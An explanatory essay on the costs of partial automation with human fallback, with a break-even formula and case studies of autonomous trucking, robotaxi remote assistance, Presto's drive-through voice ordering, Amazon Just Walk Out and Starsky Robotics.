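# The Economics of Partial Automation with Human Fallback

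## What human fallback is and the forms it takes

In partial automation, a machine does part of a job and people do the rest. An airliner on autopilot works this way, and so does a chemical plant where a computer runs the valves and an operator sits at the console. Human fallback means having a person who decides or takes over when the automated system cannot or should not continue. That person costs money, often even on days when nothing goes wrong, so a buyer has to ask whether a machine that does most of the job saves any money if someone must still stand by.

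When software does the driving, the labor cost of human fallback depends largely on how the person stands by. Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations* (May 2025) describes a truck that drives itself with an observer in the driver's seat, so every hour on the road still takes an hour of somebody's working day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, which is far less labor per vehicle.

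### The costs on each side

Comparing an automated system with the manual work it would replace requires six quantities, each defined for one unit of work, such as a mile, a ride or a report.

- H, the human-only cost, is what the unit costs when people do all of it.
- A, the machine cost, is what the automated system costs per unit without any human time.
- M, the review cost, is the human time that goes into watching or checking every unit, whether or not anything is wrong, in money.
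- p, the fallback rate, is the share of units that a person has to rescue, finish or redo.
- F, the fallback cost, is what one such rescue costs, including the handover and the delay.
- E, the residual error cost, is the expected loss from errors that nobody catches. People make such errors too when they work alone, and E_H stands for the loss from those.

The cost of human fallback (F) can exceed the cost of having a human do the whole job (H). Someone who inherits a half-finished report may have to read it, work out what went wrong and undo some of it before doing the same work they would have done from scratch. The break-even fallback rate is the value of p at which automation with fallback costs the same as human-only work.

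Discussions of automation tend to focus on A, the machine's cost, and p, how often it fails. M, which covers monitoring, is easier to overlook. People have to step in less often when the machine improves, but the amount of monitoring stays the same until someone decides to reduce it.

### Four ways to keep a person available

The simplest arrangement keeps a person present throughout, like the operator in a control room or the safety driver in a test car. The cost grows with hours of operation, and nearly all of it is M. The wage is the same whether the machine fails once a year or once an hour, so improvements in the technology save no labor until the person is removed.

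A firm can instead divide the job by stage, giving the easy stretch to the machine and the hard ones to people. In trucking, trailers move between human-driven and driverless trucks at transfer hubs, which are yards near highways. The cost of human fallback then grows with the number of jobs. A 200-mile load and a 1,000-mile load both need a person at each end and a handover at each hub, so the expense is easier to recover on the longer haul. The human stages keep their own H, and the automated stretch has to save enough to pay for the handovers.

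People can also be on call. The standard vocabulary for this comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. For example, when a car stops for an object in its lane, an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. Waymo describes its service as remote assistance in which staff answer the car's requests without watching it continuously, and the software may reject their advice.

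The cost of on-call staff has two parts. One, p times F, grows with the number of requests and the time each takes. The other pays for staff to be available. A fleet that sends no requests at four in the morning still needs somebody awake to receive one, and this costs about the same for ten cars as for a hundred. A small pilot's cost per ride will therefore be high even if the technology is good, and is a poor guide to the cost at scale.

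In the last arrangement, people approve or review the output. This is the usual arrangement for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing code or filling in records. The cost grows with volume, since an agent that writes twice as many code changes gives its reviewers twice as much to read. A manager can cut M by having people check only a sample, but then more errors slip through and E rises, so the total saving is smaller than the payroll saving.

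Real deployments mix these forms of fallback. Waymo has a separate team in the United States that coordinates with emergency responders and handles the aftermath of collisions. This work is rarer and presumably more expensive than telling a car to drive over a bag, and an average F would hide the difference.

### Levels 3 and 4, and the safe stop

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system drives everywhere a person could). The levels are defined by which roles the person and the system each have. They apply to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can have features at several levels. At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, but the driver supervises it. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains in plain terms that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

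At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a divided highway, and a person must be ready to take over when it sends an alert. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic clearing and a snowstorm as examples of when the person would have to take over. The person need not watch the road. SAE compares them to someone who notices a fire alarm without having monitored it. But they must be present, qualified and awake, because the standard provides only that the system will keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the alert.

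At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to drive. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system itself must reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In SAE's example, a driverless car in a city center has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is the most important one for labor costs. A Level 3 system relies on a person for safety, while at Level 4 the person restores service. SAE defines remote assistance as help that lets the trip continue. If the person at Level 3 has fallen asleep, the car may crash, whereas if a Level 4 assistant is absent, the car stays parked and the passenger arrives late. Physical distance matters less. The standard allows a Level 3 user to work remotely, but if every vehicle needs its own user, a remote one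 costs about as much as one in the vehicle.

Level 3 fallback is free in a private car, since the owner would be sitting there anyway, but a freight company that adopts Level 3 has to buy the automation and still pay a driver. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, reports that the trucking industry would very much like to avoid settling at Level 3. The driver's wage alone would be enough reason.

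What counts as a safe stop, or "minimal risk condition," is disputed. SAE's definition allows a vehicle to stop in its current path, which may be a live lane of traffic. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this erases the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4. If any stop the system can manage qualifies, then a system that can only halt in its lane always achieves one, so it counts as Level 4 and no system is left at Level 3. The post proposes judging the stop by what the road and the rest of the vehicle allow, regardless of the software's own limits. Stopping in the lane would be acceptable if a driveshaft broke in heavy traffic, but not if a collision with a deer disabled the sensors, because the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder and only its automated driver was unable to get it there.

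This looks to me like the right test for costs too, whatever becomes of the terminology.

A vehicle stopped on a wide shoulder can wait for a busy assistant, but one stopped in a live lane holds up traffic and risks a rear-end collision, so F rises by the minute. Much of it falls on people who never agreed to the arrangement. The common UN rules for automated driving, which UN News (2026) reported in June, require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, but these reports may not reveal bad stops. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in April, is based on the objection that the text neither defined a stop in an unsafe place nor required manufacturers to report one.

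### Seconds or minutes

Human fallback costs less for a system that can stop and wait, partly because a small staff can serve many machines. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles, each needing three minutes of help every two hours, requests would add up to 150 minutes of work per hour, or two and a half people's time. Six people could handle that and most busy periods, provided vehicles can wait briefly for help. This arrangement fails when a storm or power cut affects the whole fleet at once, so the fleet operator must either staff for such events or accept that many vehicles will be stopped in the street.

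The other reason is that a person needs time to understand what is going on. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act within seconds cannot do that, and has to have been following this particular machine all along. That person therefore can't be shared among several machines, and has to be paid for every hour the machine runs.

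Under Bainbridge's design rule, a machine should shut itself down where shutdown is simple and cheap. The standard example of a process that nobody can simply stop is an aircraft in flight. If a process can run on safely for several minutes after a failure, a person has time to work out what is happening and then act. When failures unfold faster than that, highly practiced manual responses may give the person some extra time, but they require frequent training on a realistic simulator. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

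When an AI agent doing office work stops before sending a letter, the draft can wait until morning. But if it stops halfway through updating live customer records, it may leave them inconsistent, and someone has to step in quickly. Designing the task so that the agent can stop at any point without causing harm can save more on fallback than modestly improving the agent.

### What automation leaves to people

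Bainbridge's larger argument is that automation can make the human fallback worse. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in her sense as a solution that makes a problem bigger. A designer automates whatever a machine can do and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Without the easy work that kept their skills fresh, operators are less prepared for the hard work that remains, which needs those skills most.

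Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from around 1950 that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also reports an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse because checking the computer added to the operators' workload. They still made the decisions themselves, so M replaced none of the old labor.

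Several of her points affect the budget. Workers whose jobs have shrunk to monitoring may insist on their old pay as the last sign of their status, so wages need not fall as the job shrinks. Early deployments can get good fallback for less money than later ones because they can employ former manual operators, who have skills their successors will never acquire. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because they seldom need anyone to step in, so F may rise as p falls.

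*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper about process plants and flight decks, and it contains no cost estimates. Its half-hour limit on attention comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, so it does not directly apply to a reviewer who reads a new document every ten minutes. But the mechanism is general enough that *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the paper to white-collar work in which AI agents do the task and a human monitors them.

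### So-so automation

Even a fallback that works may leave little gain. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates two effects of automation on the demand for labor. Machines take over tasks that people did, which reduces demand. Production also becomes cheaper, which raises output and the demand for people in the remaining tasks. The second effect is proportional to the cost saving. "So-so technologies" displace workers but save too little for the second effect to offset the first.

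Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human representatives but which, they write, people generally consider low in quality. They offer no measurement of this. A firm's accounts might well show a healthy saving, but they leave out the half hour a customer spends in a phone menu. Anyone who estimates E has to decide whose losses to count, because a system can save its owner money and still be so-so, or worse, for everyone together.

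Human fallback brings a technology closer to being so-so because M and F reduce the saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect larger gains where labor is scarce and wages are high, but fallback weakens this common argument for automating because fallback workers draw wages too. If the automated system still needs 80 percent of the manual job's paid hours at the same hourly wage, raising that wage by a dollar increases the system's cost advantage by only 20 cents for each hour of the manual job.

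## How to calculate whether automation with human fallback pays

The calculation has four steps: choosing the unit of work, listing every person the system still needs, pricing their time, and comparing the total with the cost of having people do everything. The arithmetic is easy, and the worst mistakes tend to come from leaving people off the list in the second step.

### The unit of work

A unit should be a piece of finished work that somebody accepts, such as a drive-through order that the kitchen prepares correctly. Looser units make the machine look better than it is. If the unit is a car greeted, a voice system that greets every car scores 100% even if it gets one order in five wrong.

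Arc, a startup that sells voice ordering for drive-throughs, claims to get more than 95 percent of orders right. According to Fortune (2026), the company checks both whether the AI finished the order without human help and whether the food matched what the customer asked for. That is a good definition, but the remaining orders still have to be split into those an employee had to finish, which belong in p, and wrong orders that nobody noticed, which belong in E.

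Arc also claims that its system raises the average bill by 4 to 5 percent. Only the profit on those extra sales can be subtracted from A. On a $12 order, a 5 percent increase is 60 cents, and the profit is what remains after the restaurant pays for the additional food.

H should likewise include only money that the employer stops paying. *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023), which contains the annual report of Presto, another drive-through voice company, describes restaurant staff who no longer take orders through a headset and can concentrate on tasks such as assembling the food. A restaurant that keeps the same people on the same shifts may serve customers faster, but it has not saved H.

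### Listing the people and pricing their time

Human effort is easy to miss because few people measure it. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper in favor of human-agent collaboration, argues that evaluations of AI agents concentrate on accuracy and often ignore the burden on the people who guide and correct the agents. A buyer can use the following checklist for any system.

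| People | Why a count misses them | Where they belong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who watch or check every unit | They work for a contractor, perhaps abroad | M |
| Staff who finish or redo failed units | The customer's own employees do it between other duties | pF |
| Staff on call | The estimate covers only the minutes they spend helping | pF or a fixed cost |
| People who label data and test the system | Their pay sits in the research budget | M if the work grows with volume, otherwise development |
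| Technical and customer support | Their pay sits in general overhead | pF if failures cause the work, otherwise a fixed cost |
| Supervisors, trainers and recruiters | Nobody connects them with the machine | The hourly price of the people they manage |
| Customers who wait, repeat themselves or fix mistakes | Nobody pays them | F or E, if the decision-maker counts their time |
| Police, fire crews and other public workers | A city pays them | F, on the same condition |

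The price of an hour should be everything the employer pays for it, including payroll taxes, holidays and the cost of replacing people who quit. If that comes to $30 and rescuers spend 60 percent of their shift on rescues and the rest waiting, a six-minute rescue costs $5. At 20 percent, it costs $15. An estimate based only on the length of calls would put it at $3 because it leaves out the waiting. A buyer can instead enter the whole shift as a fixed cost and take those wages out of F. Either method works as long as the buyer doesn't count the same hour twice.

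Unpaid labor is harder to account for. If a fire crew of four spends 20 minutes getting past a stalled driverless car, the city has supplied 80 minutes of work that does not appear in the car company's books. The company can leave this work out of its own profit forecast, at least until the city sends a bill or restricts the service, but a regulator assessing whether the system is worth having has to include it.

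### The break-even condition

Automation pays when

A + M + pF + E < H + E_H

The left side is the cost of a unit with the machine and its human fallback, and the right side is the cost when people do all the work. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the break-even fallback rate, p*:

p* = (H + E_H − A − M − E) / F

The numerator is the amount the machine saves on a unit that needs no human help. Dividing it by the cost of having a human handle a failed unit gives the share of units that can fail before automation stops saving money.

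Suppose a task costs $10 by hand (H). The machine costs $1 per unit (A), review costs $2 (M), and a rescue costs $12 (F), which is more than doing the job from scratch. If people and the machine make equally costly errors, E and E_H cancel out. The break-even failure rate is then p* = (10 − 1 − 2) / 12, or about 58 percent, and automation saves money if the machine fails less often than that.

If M rises to $9, perhaps because a careful reviewer has to repeat most of the work, the top of the fraction becomes 10 − 1 − 9 and p* falls to zero. Even a machine that never needed human fallback would only break even, so greater reliability can't make it pay unless it also leads someone to cut the review.

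The estimate of F, the cost of a rescue, should come from units that the automation failed to complete. These units are often harder than average, so the average cost of handling a unit manually will often underestimate F.

Estimating E takes more work. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give the total cost of an automated decision as the cost of automation, plus the cost of oversight, plus expected loss, which correspond to A, M and E. Their equation has no separate term for rescues, and they use it to find the cheapest level of automation rather than to compare automation with manual work. But their formula for expected loss is useful for estimating E. It multiplies the chance that the system fails by the chance that the failure gets past the controls and by the average damage when it does.

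Suppose the machine makes a serious mistake on 2 percent of units, the reviewer misses a quarter of those mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $500. E is then $2.50. If E_H is 50 cents, the break-even rate in the first example drops from 58 to 42 percent. The breakdown also helps judge proposals to check less. Halving M would save $1 per unit, but if hurried reviewers then missed 35 percent of the mistakes instead of 25, E would rise by $1 and cancel the saving.

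Any such estimate is least reliable when losses are rare and enormous. Srivastava and Sah apply their method to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They divide that loss by an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90 percent chance that a failure would do harm, and conclude that the release had a 98 percent chance of failing. This treats the loss from one disaster as the average over many releases. We can roughly judge from a single disaster how bad a failure can be, but we learn very little about how often to expect one.

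### Why review and rescue costs behave differently

The owner pays to review every unit but pays for rescue only on units that fail. The table shows the cost per unit at the example's two review costs, with A at $1, F at $12 and equal error costs. Manual work costs $10.

| Fallback rate (p) | Cost per unit if M = $2 | Cost per unit if M = $9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9.00 | $16.00 |
| 20% | $5.40 | $12.40 |
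| 5% | $3.60 | $10.60 |
| 0% | $3.00 | $10.00 |

As the technology improves, the owner moves down a column, and each halving of the fallback rate saves less than the one before. Going from 20 to 10 percent saves $1.20 per unit, going to 5 percent saves another 60 cents, and going to 2.5 percent saves another 30. The cost of review doesn't change. A team should therefore usually work on failures first if its machine is unreliable, but may gain more from making review quicker if the machine rarely fails.

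An owner can reduce the cost of rescues by fixing the most common failure or making handovers easier, but reducing M means changing what reviewers do, which can affect E. Cutting M by a dollar saves a dollar on every unit, while cutting F by a dollar saves an average of p dollars per unit, or 5 cents when 5 percent of units fail.

### Presto and the people outside the headline figure

Presto Automation, a California company that had long sold payment tablets to restaurants, moved into drive-through voice ordering in the early 2020s. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that more than 95 percent of orders went through without intervention.

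The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (SEC, 2025), describes how Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. Human agents in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and software converted the confirmation to speech. In the original version, agents entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed an agent to enter about 70 percent of orders.

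The 95 percent figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the company was reporting it without disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work." Even by that measure, only certain restaurants reached 95 percent. The average for Presto's own technology was 85 percent, so restaurant staff stepped in on 15 percent of orders, in addition to the agents' work.

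The made-up prices from the worked example illustrate how much this kind of omission matters. Someone who believed the headline would set M at zero and p at 5 percent, and get $1.60 per order. Including the agents at $2 per order and raising p to 15 percent gives $4.80, which is three times as much but still less than $10.

A system like this may well save money even if a person is involved every time. If a rescue costs $5 instead of $12, p* in the first example is 140 percent, so automation pays even when every unit needs rescuing. The saving then comes mostly from cheaper human work and would shrink if the agents' wages rose. Presto reported in October 2023 that it was "close to profitable" at the individual restaurant level with the human support it had at the time.

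An outsider would have struggled to check this because Presto put the agents' pay under "other costs," along with software amortization, product support and payments to certain vendors. The same annual report lists 137 full-time employees and 149 contractors, most of them agents, so Presto may have had almost as many agents as full-time employees.

The SEC found that Presto had misled investors and ordered it to commit no further violations. It imposed no fine, after considering the company's financial condition, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then Nasdaq had delisted the shares, the main lender had foreclosed, and a group of investors that included the lender had bought the business at auction. Presto (2025) announced that the new owners were investing $18 million. Besides agents' wages, the old company had heavy interest costs and was losing tablet customers, so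 its collapse does not prove that the voice product could never have been profitable.

In 2024 Presto introduced a version of its drive-thru ordering system called Pure AI, which dropped the off-site agents and passed orders the software could not handle straight to restaurant staff. The company also expected staff to step in less often. Any failures that remain take up the time of the restaurant's own employees, so a restaurant comparing the two versions has to add the cost of that time to the vendor's price. Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system* reported in January 2026 that 12 restaurant brands were using the technology at hundreds of locations. Presto's co-founder said that accuracy had improved but would not give a number. In April, when Presto announced an expansion at Dairy Queen, it also declined to give CX Dive more specific performance figures.

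### Just Walk Out and the line between training and checking

Amazon launched Just Walk Out in 2018. Cameras, weight sensors and AI recorded what shoppers took, and Amazon charged them after they left, with no checkout. In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that as of mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labeling images and videos to train the system and double-checking some transactions. In *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), it noted that Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged that staff did both kinds of work.

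DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that, as of mid-2022, Amazon's system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. If each review took as long as planned, reviewing cost 14 to 35 times what Amazon had intended per sale.

The story spread widely in April 2024, often as a claim that workers in India were watching people shop. Telecoms.com's *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* reported that Amazon called this version "erroneous," and the evidence points to people reviewing video afterward to get the bill right. This affects the cost, because people who review video later can work through a queue at a steady pace instead of being on duty whenever the shop is open. A count of human work should include either kind.

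Dividing those workers' time between development and M is harder. Labeling a video can improve the system for every future customer, so it resembles development, while checking a bill helps only with that bill and belongs in M. If the 1,000 people mostly labeled videos, the running cost may have been modest and likely to fall, but if they mostly checked bills, each new shop would have needed more of them. Because the same staff did both, the split can't be worked out from the headcount alone. A buyer considering a similar vendor should ask how many hours staff spend on each task and how those hours changed as sales grew.

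Amazon dropped Just Walk Out from its US Fresh grocery stores in April 2024 in favor of smart shopping carts, saying that people buying a lot of groceries wanted to see the running total. It later closed both its Go and Fresh chains (FoodNavigator-USA, *Amazon retreats in grocery with Fresh and Go closures*, 2026). Amazon said the stores had not produced a distinctive enough experience or the right "economic structure" for large-scale expansion (Vending Connection, *Company to Close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh Physical Stores*). That structure includes rent, stock and much else besides reviewers. Other companies still use the checkout technology, at more than 360 locations by Amazon's January 2026 count. The figure of 700 reviews is for 2022 and may be far from what those locations need today.

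### Starsky and the miles that still needed a driver

Starsky Robotics, a trucking startup, wanted drivers to work from an office instead of the cab. In the company's public launch post, *Starsky Robotics*, Seltz-Axmacher (2017) described a 140-mile delivery on which the truck drove itself for 120 miles. That is 86 percent of the distance, but not necessarily 86 percent of the labor.

The company's plan shows why that would be wrong. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* explains that a remote driver would always monitor the truck, take control when necessary and drive the last stretch of each delivery. Monitoring, M, therefore applies to every highway mile. With one remote driver per truck, the trip would take as many paid hours as before. An office job might be easier to fill than one that keeps people away from home, but to save much labor, each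 driver would have had to watch several trucks.

Starsky ran a truck with nobody in it on a short trip in Florida in 2019, and closed in early 2020 after about $20 million of investment. Co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher wrote in a blog post, quoted by FreightWaves, that investors preferred competitors with more impressive AI features, did not value safety work they could not see, and disliked a techncompany operating its own trucks. He said he had been slow to realize that venture capitalists would rather have a $1 billion business with a 90 percent margin than a $5 billion business with a 50 percent margin. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations* reports that he also cited a recession in trucking, and blamed bad timing above all.

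This is a founder's explanation of his own company's failure, and it includes no cost per mile, so it cannot show whether Starsky's trucks would have met the break-even condition. It does show that meeting the condition may not be enough, because a business that pays people for every mile can be cheaper than its manual competitors and still have margins too thin for the investors it depends on. Seltz-Axmacher expected funding for the field to run out and hoped for another unmanned highway test within five years. By May 2025, Aurora's trucks were driving themselves, but with observers aboard.

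### Fixed costs and volume

Starsky's head of trucking operations, Paul Schlegel, described a different problem in Overdrive's *'Venture capital is a little fickle'*. He had built a fairly traditional trucking business of as many as 50 trucks, which he said was "very close to making money" when a funding round collapsed in November 2019. But a trucking operation could not immediately cover the cost of developing the technology. A company in this position can lose money overall even if each additional trip is profitable.

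To include such costs, add up what the system costs in a year regardless of use, and divide by the number of units. Suppose a service needs a coordinator on duty day and night, whose wages are not in F. At $30 an hour, this costs about $262,000 a year. Adding $198,000 for the year's share of development brings the yearly fixed cost to $460,000.

With M at $2 and p at 20 percent, each unit in the earlier example costs $5.40 before fixed cost, which is $4.60 less than manual work. The service therefore needs 100,000 units a year to recover its fixed cost. In a pilot with 20,000 units, fixed cost adds $23 per unit, bringing the total to $28.40, compared with $10 for manual work. At 400,000 units and the same fallback rate, fixed cost adds only $1.15 per unit, and the total is $6.55.

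In practice, staffing grows in steps because one coordinator can handle only so many calls before the service needs a second. Development costs belong in the calculation when deciding whether to build a system, but only future spending counts when deciding whether to keep one running, because the development money has already been spent.

In the year to June 2023, Presto could be close to profitable at each restaurant and still report an operating loss of $56.4 million. It spent $21.3 million on research and development, with a team that was by then working mainly on voice. That is about $63,000 for each of the 338 restaurants where its voice product was live that June, but it would be about $4,300 each across 5,000 restaurants.

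Review does not become cheaper per unit as volume grows. Presto warned investors that expanding to more restaurants would require more agents until it reduced its reliance on them or made them more efficient. If M is $9 and p is 5 percent, the machine in the example loses 60 cents on every unit before fixed costs, or $12,000 on a pilot of 20,000 units and $240,000 on 400,000.

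## How much of a task to automate: theory and estimates

The break-even condition applies to a machine of fixed accuracy, but a buyer often has to choose the accuracy too. A more accurate machine costs more but leaves people less to do. If the last few points of accuracy are expensive enough, the cheapest choice is to buy a machine that does most of the task and have people do the rest permanently.

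*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost model, a survey and US job data to argue that a firm trying to cut costs will often automate only part of a task and never go further. Its estimates support this for a firm that builds its own system, but much less for firms that share one.

### Why the last few points of accuracy cost so much

For one task over a given period, the total cost in their model is

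C = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ

W is the wage bill when people do everything, or H times the number of units. δ is the share of the work that AI could take over in principle, r is the share of that part which the chosen system actually saves, and κ is the cost of building and running the system. If δ is 80 percent and r is 75 percent, people still do 40 percent of the work, which is the 20 percent that AI could not take over plus a quarter of the other 80 percent.

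Both r and κ rise with accuracy, but κ rises at an increasing rate. Li and colleagues measured this by further training an existing image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size. On a yes/no task, their small configuration saves 80.4 percent of the labor. Their medium one saves 91.1 percent, but uses four times as much data and 100 times as much computing for training.

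Stopping early is worse on a hard task. When the system must sort images into 500 categories, the same increase in size raises the labor saving from 35.1 to 75.1 percent.

### How accuracy becomes saved labor

To get from accuracy to hours, the model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. A choice among 500 has ln 500, or 6.21, which is as much uncertainty as nine yes/no questions. Li and colleagues assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty the person has to remove, so that

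r = (U_task − U_AI) / (U_task − U_req)

Here U_task is the uncertainty at the start, U_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has done its part, and U_req is the uncertainty allowed in the finished job. Suppose a biologist has to identify an animal with certainty from 500 equally likely species. An AI system that cuts the list to ten equally likely species rules out 98 percent of the candidates but removes only 3.91 of the 6.21 units of uncertainty, so it saves 63 percent of the work.

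The assumption has some support from laboratory experiments in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice, and from later studies that found similar patterns in reading. But a biologist who has to fetch the specimen and put it under a microscope may need nearly as long to choose among ten species as among 500. The formula has no term for this effort, which belongs in M, so it probably overstates the saving wherever a person must look at every case.

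### A worked case

This example uses a 500-category task with δ at 80 percent and a system that lasts five years. The labor savings for the small and medium systems come from Li and colleagues, as does the fixed engineering cost of about $3.5 million. The other system costs are made up, and bring the total to $4 million for the small system, $6 million for the medium one and $12 million for one as accurate as a person. The table shows the total cost of the task, including the system.

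| Five-year wage bill | No AI | Small (r = 35.1%) | Medium (r = 75.1%) | Full (r = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | **$5.0m** | $7.6m | $8.0m | $13.0m |
| $20 million | $20.0m | $18.4m | **$14.0m** | $16.0m |
| $40 million | $40.0m | $32.8m | $22.0m | **$20.0m** |

The three employers differ only in the size of their wage bills, but together they show all three outcomes in the model. The smallest can't recover the cost of any system. The middle one stops at medium accuracy because going to full accuracy would save another $4 million in wages but cost $6 million. The largest would save enough in wages to cover the cost of full accuracy. Partial automation is cheapest for wage bills between about $10 million and $30 million.

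"Full" automation in this model covers only the part of a task that AI could do in principle. The largest employer still pays people $8 million to do the other 20 percent. A casino manager, for example, can leave watching the card tables to cameras, but the cameras will not pick up players whispering to each other.

### What the estimates show

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 US occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes on these tasks, and set the required accuracy at the level workers typically reach. The respondents, whom the paper calls domain experts, were online survey panelists who said they knew the occupation. Each task got about ten answers on average. The AI model GPT-4o estimated how many separate decisions and categories each task involved, and researchers checked its answers.

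If every firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8 percent of the pay for these visual tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. If a single system serves the whole economy, the figure is 99.6 percent, with 95.8 points from full automation. Partial automation's share of the automated pay therefore falls from more than three quarters to less than 4 percent.

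This result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that partial automation will last. In the model, it lasts as long as each firm pays for its own accuracy, but once a vendor spreads that cost over many customers, the last few points of accuracy become cheap for each of them. Li and colleagues reasonably treat the economy-wide case as an upper limit, because it assumes that one system suits every employer. But sharing the cost within a single industry group already brings the figure to 96.7 percent, and where partial automation is still the best choice at that scale, the machine does an average of 93.4 percent of the visual work.

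The firm-level result depends heavily on the fixed cost. The model takes this cost from one IBM forecasting project, adjusts it for inflation, and applies it to every task. A firm would need to spend roughly $700,000 a year on the visual part of a single task for even a perfect system with no other costs to pay for itself, which helps explain why more than 99.99 percent of firms in the model automate nothing.

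The difficulty of a task also affects how much of it is worth automating. Systems shared within an industry group could automate about 24 percent of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because their visual tasks involve few categories. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on visual tasks with more than 250 categories, and only about 6 percent of their time is worth automating, all of it through partial automation.

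All these figures concern computer vision, which affects less than 4 percent of total US pay even in the economy-wide case. The model also holds wages, output and the list of tasks fixed, and excludes any benefit from accuracy above the human level. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people would lower E below E_H, and could be worth buying even if it saved little labor.

### When labor does not come in fractions

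In the model, an employer who automates 60 percent of a worker's job saves 60 percent of the wage. Suppose the $20 million wage bill pays for 40 inspectors at $100,000 a year each. The medium system leaves 40 percent of the work, which 16 inspectors can do if they all share one building. If the inspectors work alone at 40 sites, each site still needs one, who has little to do for most of the day. The firm then pays the full $20 million in wages plus $6 million for the system.

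In general, the number of people an employer needs is the remaining work at each site, rounded up. If automation takes over 60 percent of the work at a site with three inspectors, the remaining work would occupy 1.2 of them. The site must keep two, so it saves a third of its wages instead of 60 percent. An observer in a truck cab is the extreme case, because the employer must pay a full wage even if the job takes only half of someone's attention.

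Rounding up to whole workers changes which system is best. At a site with one inspector, a more accurate system saves nothing until it takes over the inspector's last duty, when it saves the entire wage. The cheapest choice is therefore either no automation or complete automation, unless the employer can send the remaining work to a shared office or give the inspector other work that it would otherwise pay someone else to do.

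Skills can link tasks even when hours can be divided. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, starts from the observation that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the rest adds more, so an employer who judges the technology by the first few tasks may give up on it too early.

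### When handovers are expensive

Li and colleagues also assume that work passes between person and machine for free. A job might have five steps, with AI saving $5 on step 2 and $5 on step 4, and each handover costing $3. Using AI for just those two steps takes four handovers, which cost $12, more than the $10 saved. If the two steps were next to each other, there would be only two handovers, and the job would cost $4 less than it would without AI.

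Giving AI a step that a person does more cheaply can still save money. If AI costs $1 more than a person on step 3, letting it do steps 2, 3 and 4 in a row saves $9 before the cost of two handovers and $3 after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around such unbroken runs of AI steps, which it calls chains. It shows that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it can fail.

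In line with the theory, Demirer and colleagues find that the steps AI carries out tend to occur together, and that jobs in which the suitable steps are scattered use AI less. Someone planning partial automation should therefore count how often each unit of work passes between the machine and a person, as well as how many steps the machine can do.

### When one weak step spoils the product

So far we have measured the value of automating a step by the labor it saves on that step. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each step, so one bad step ruins the result. Alex Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer.

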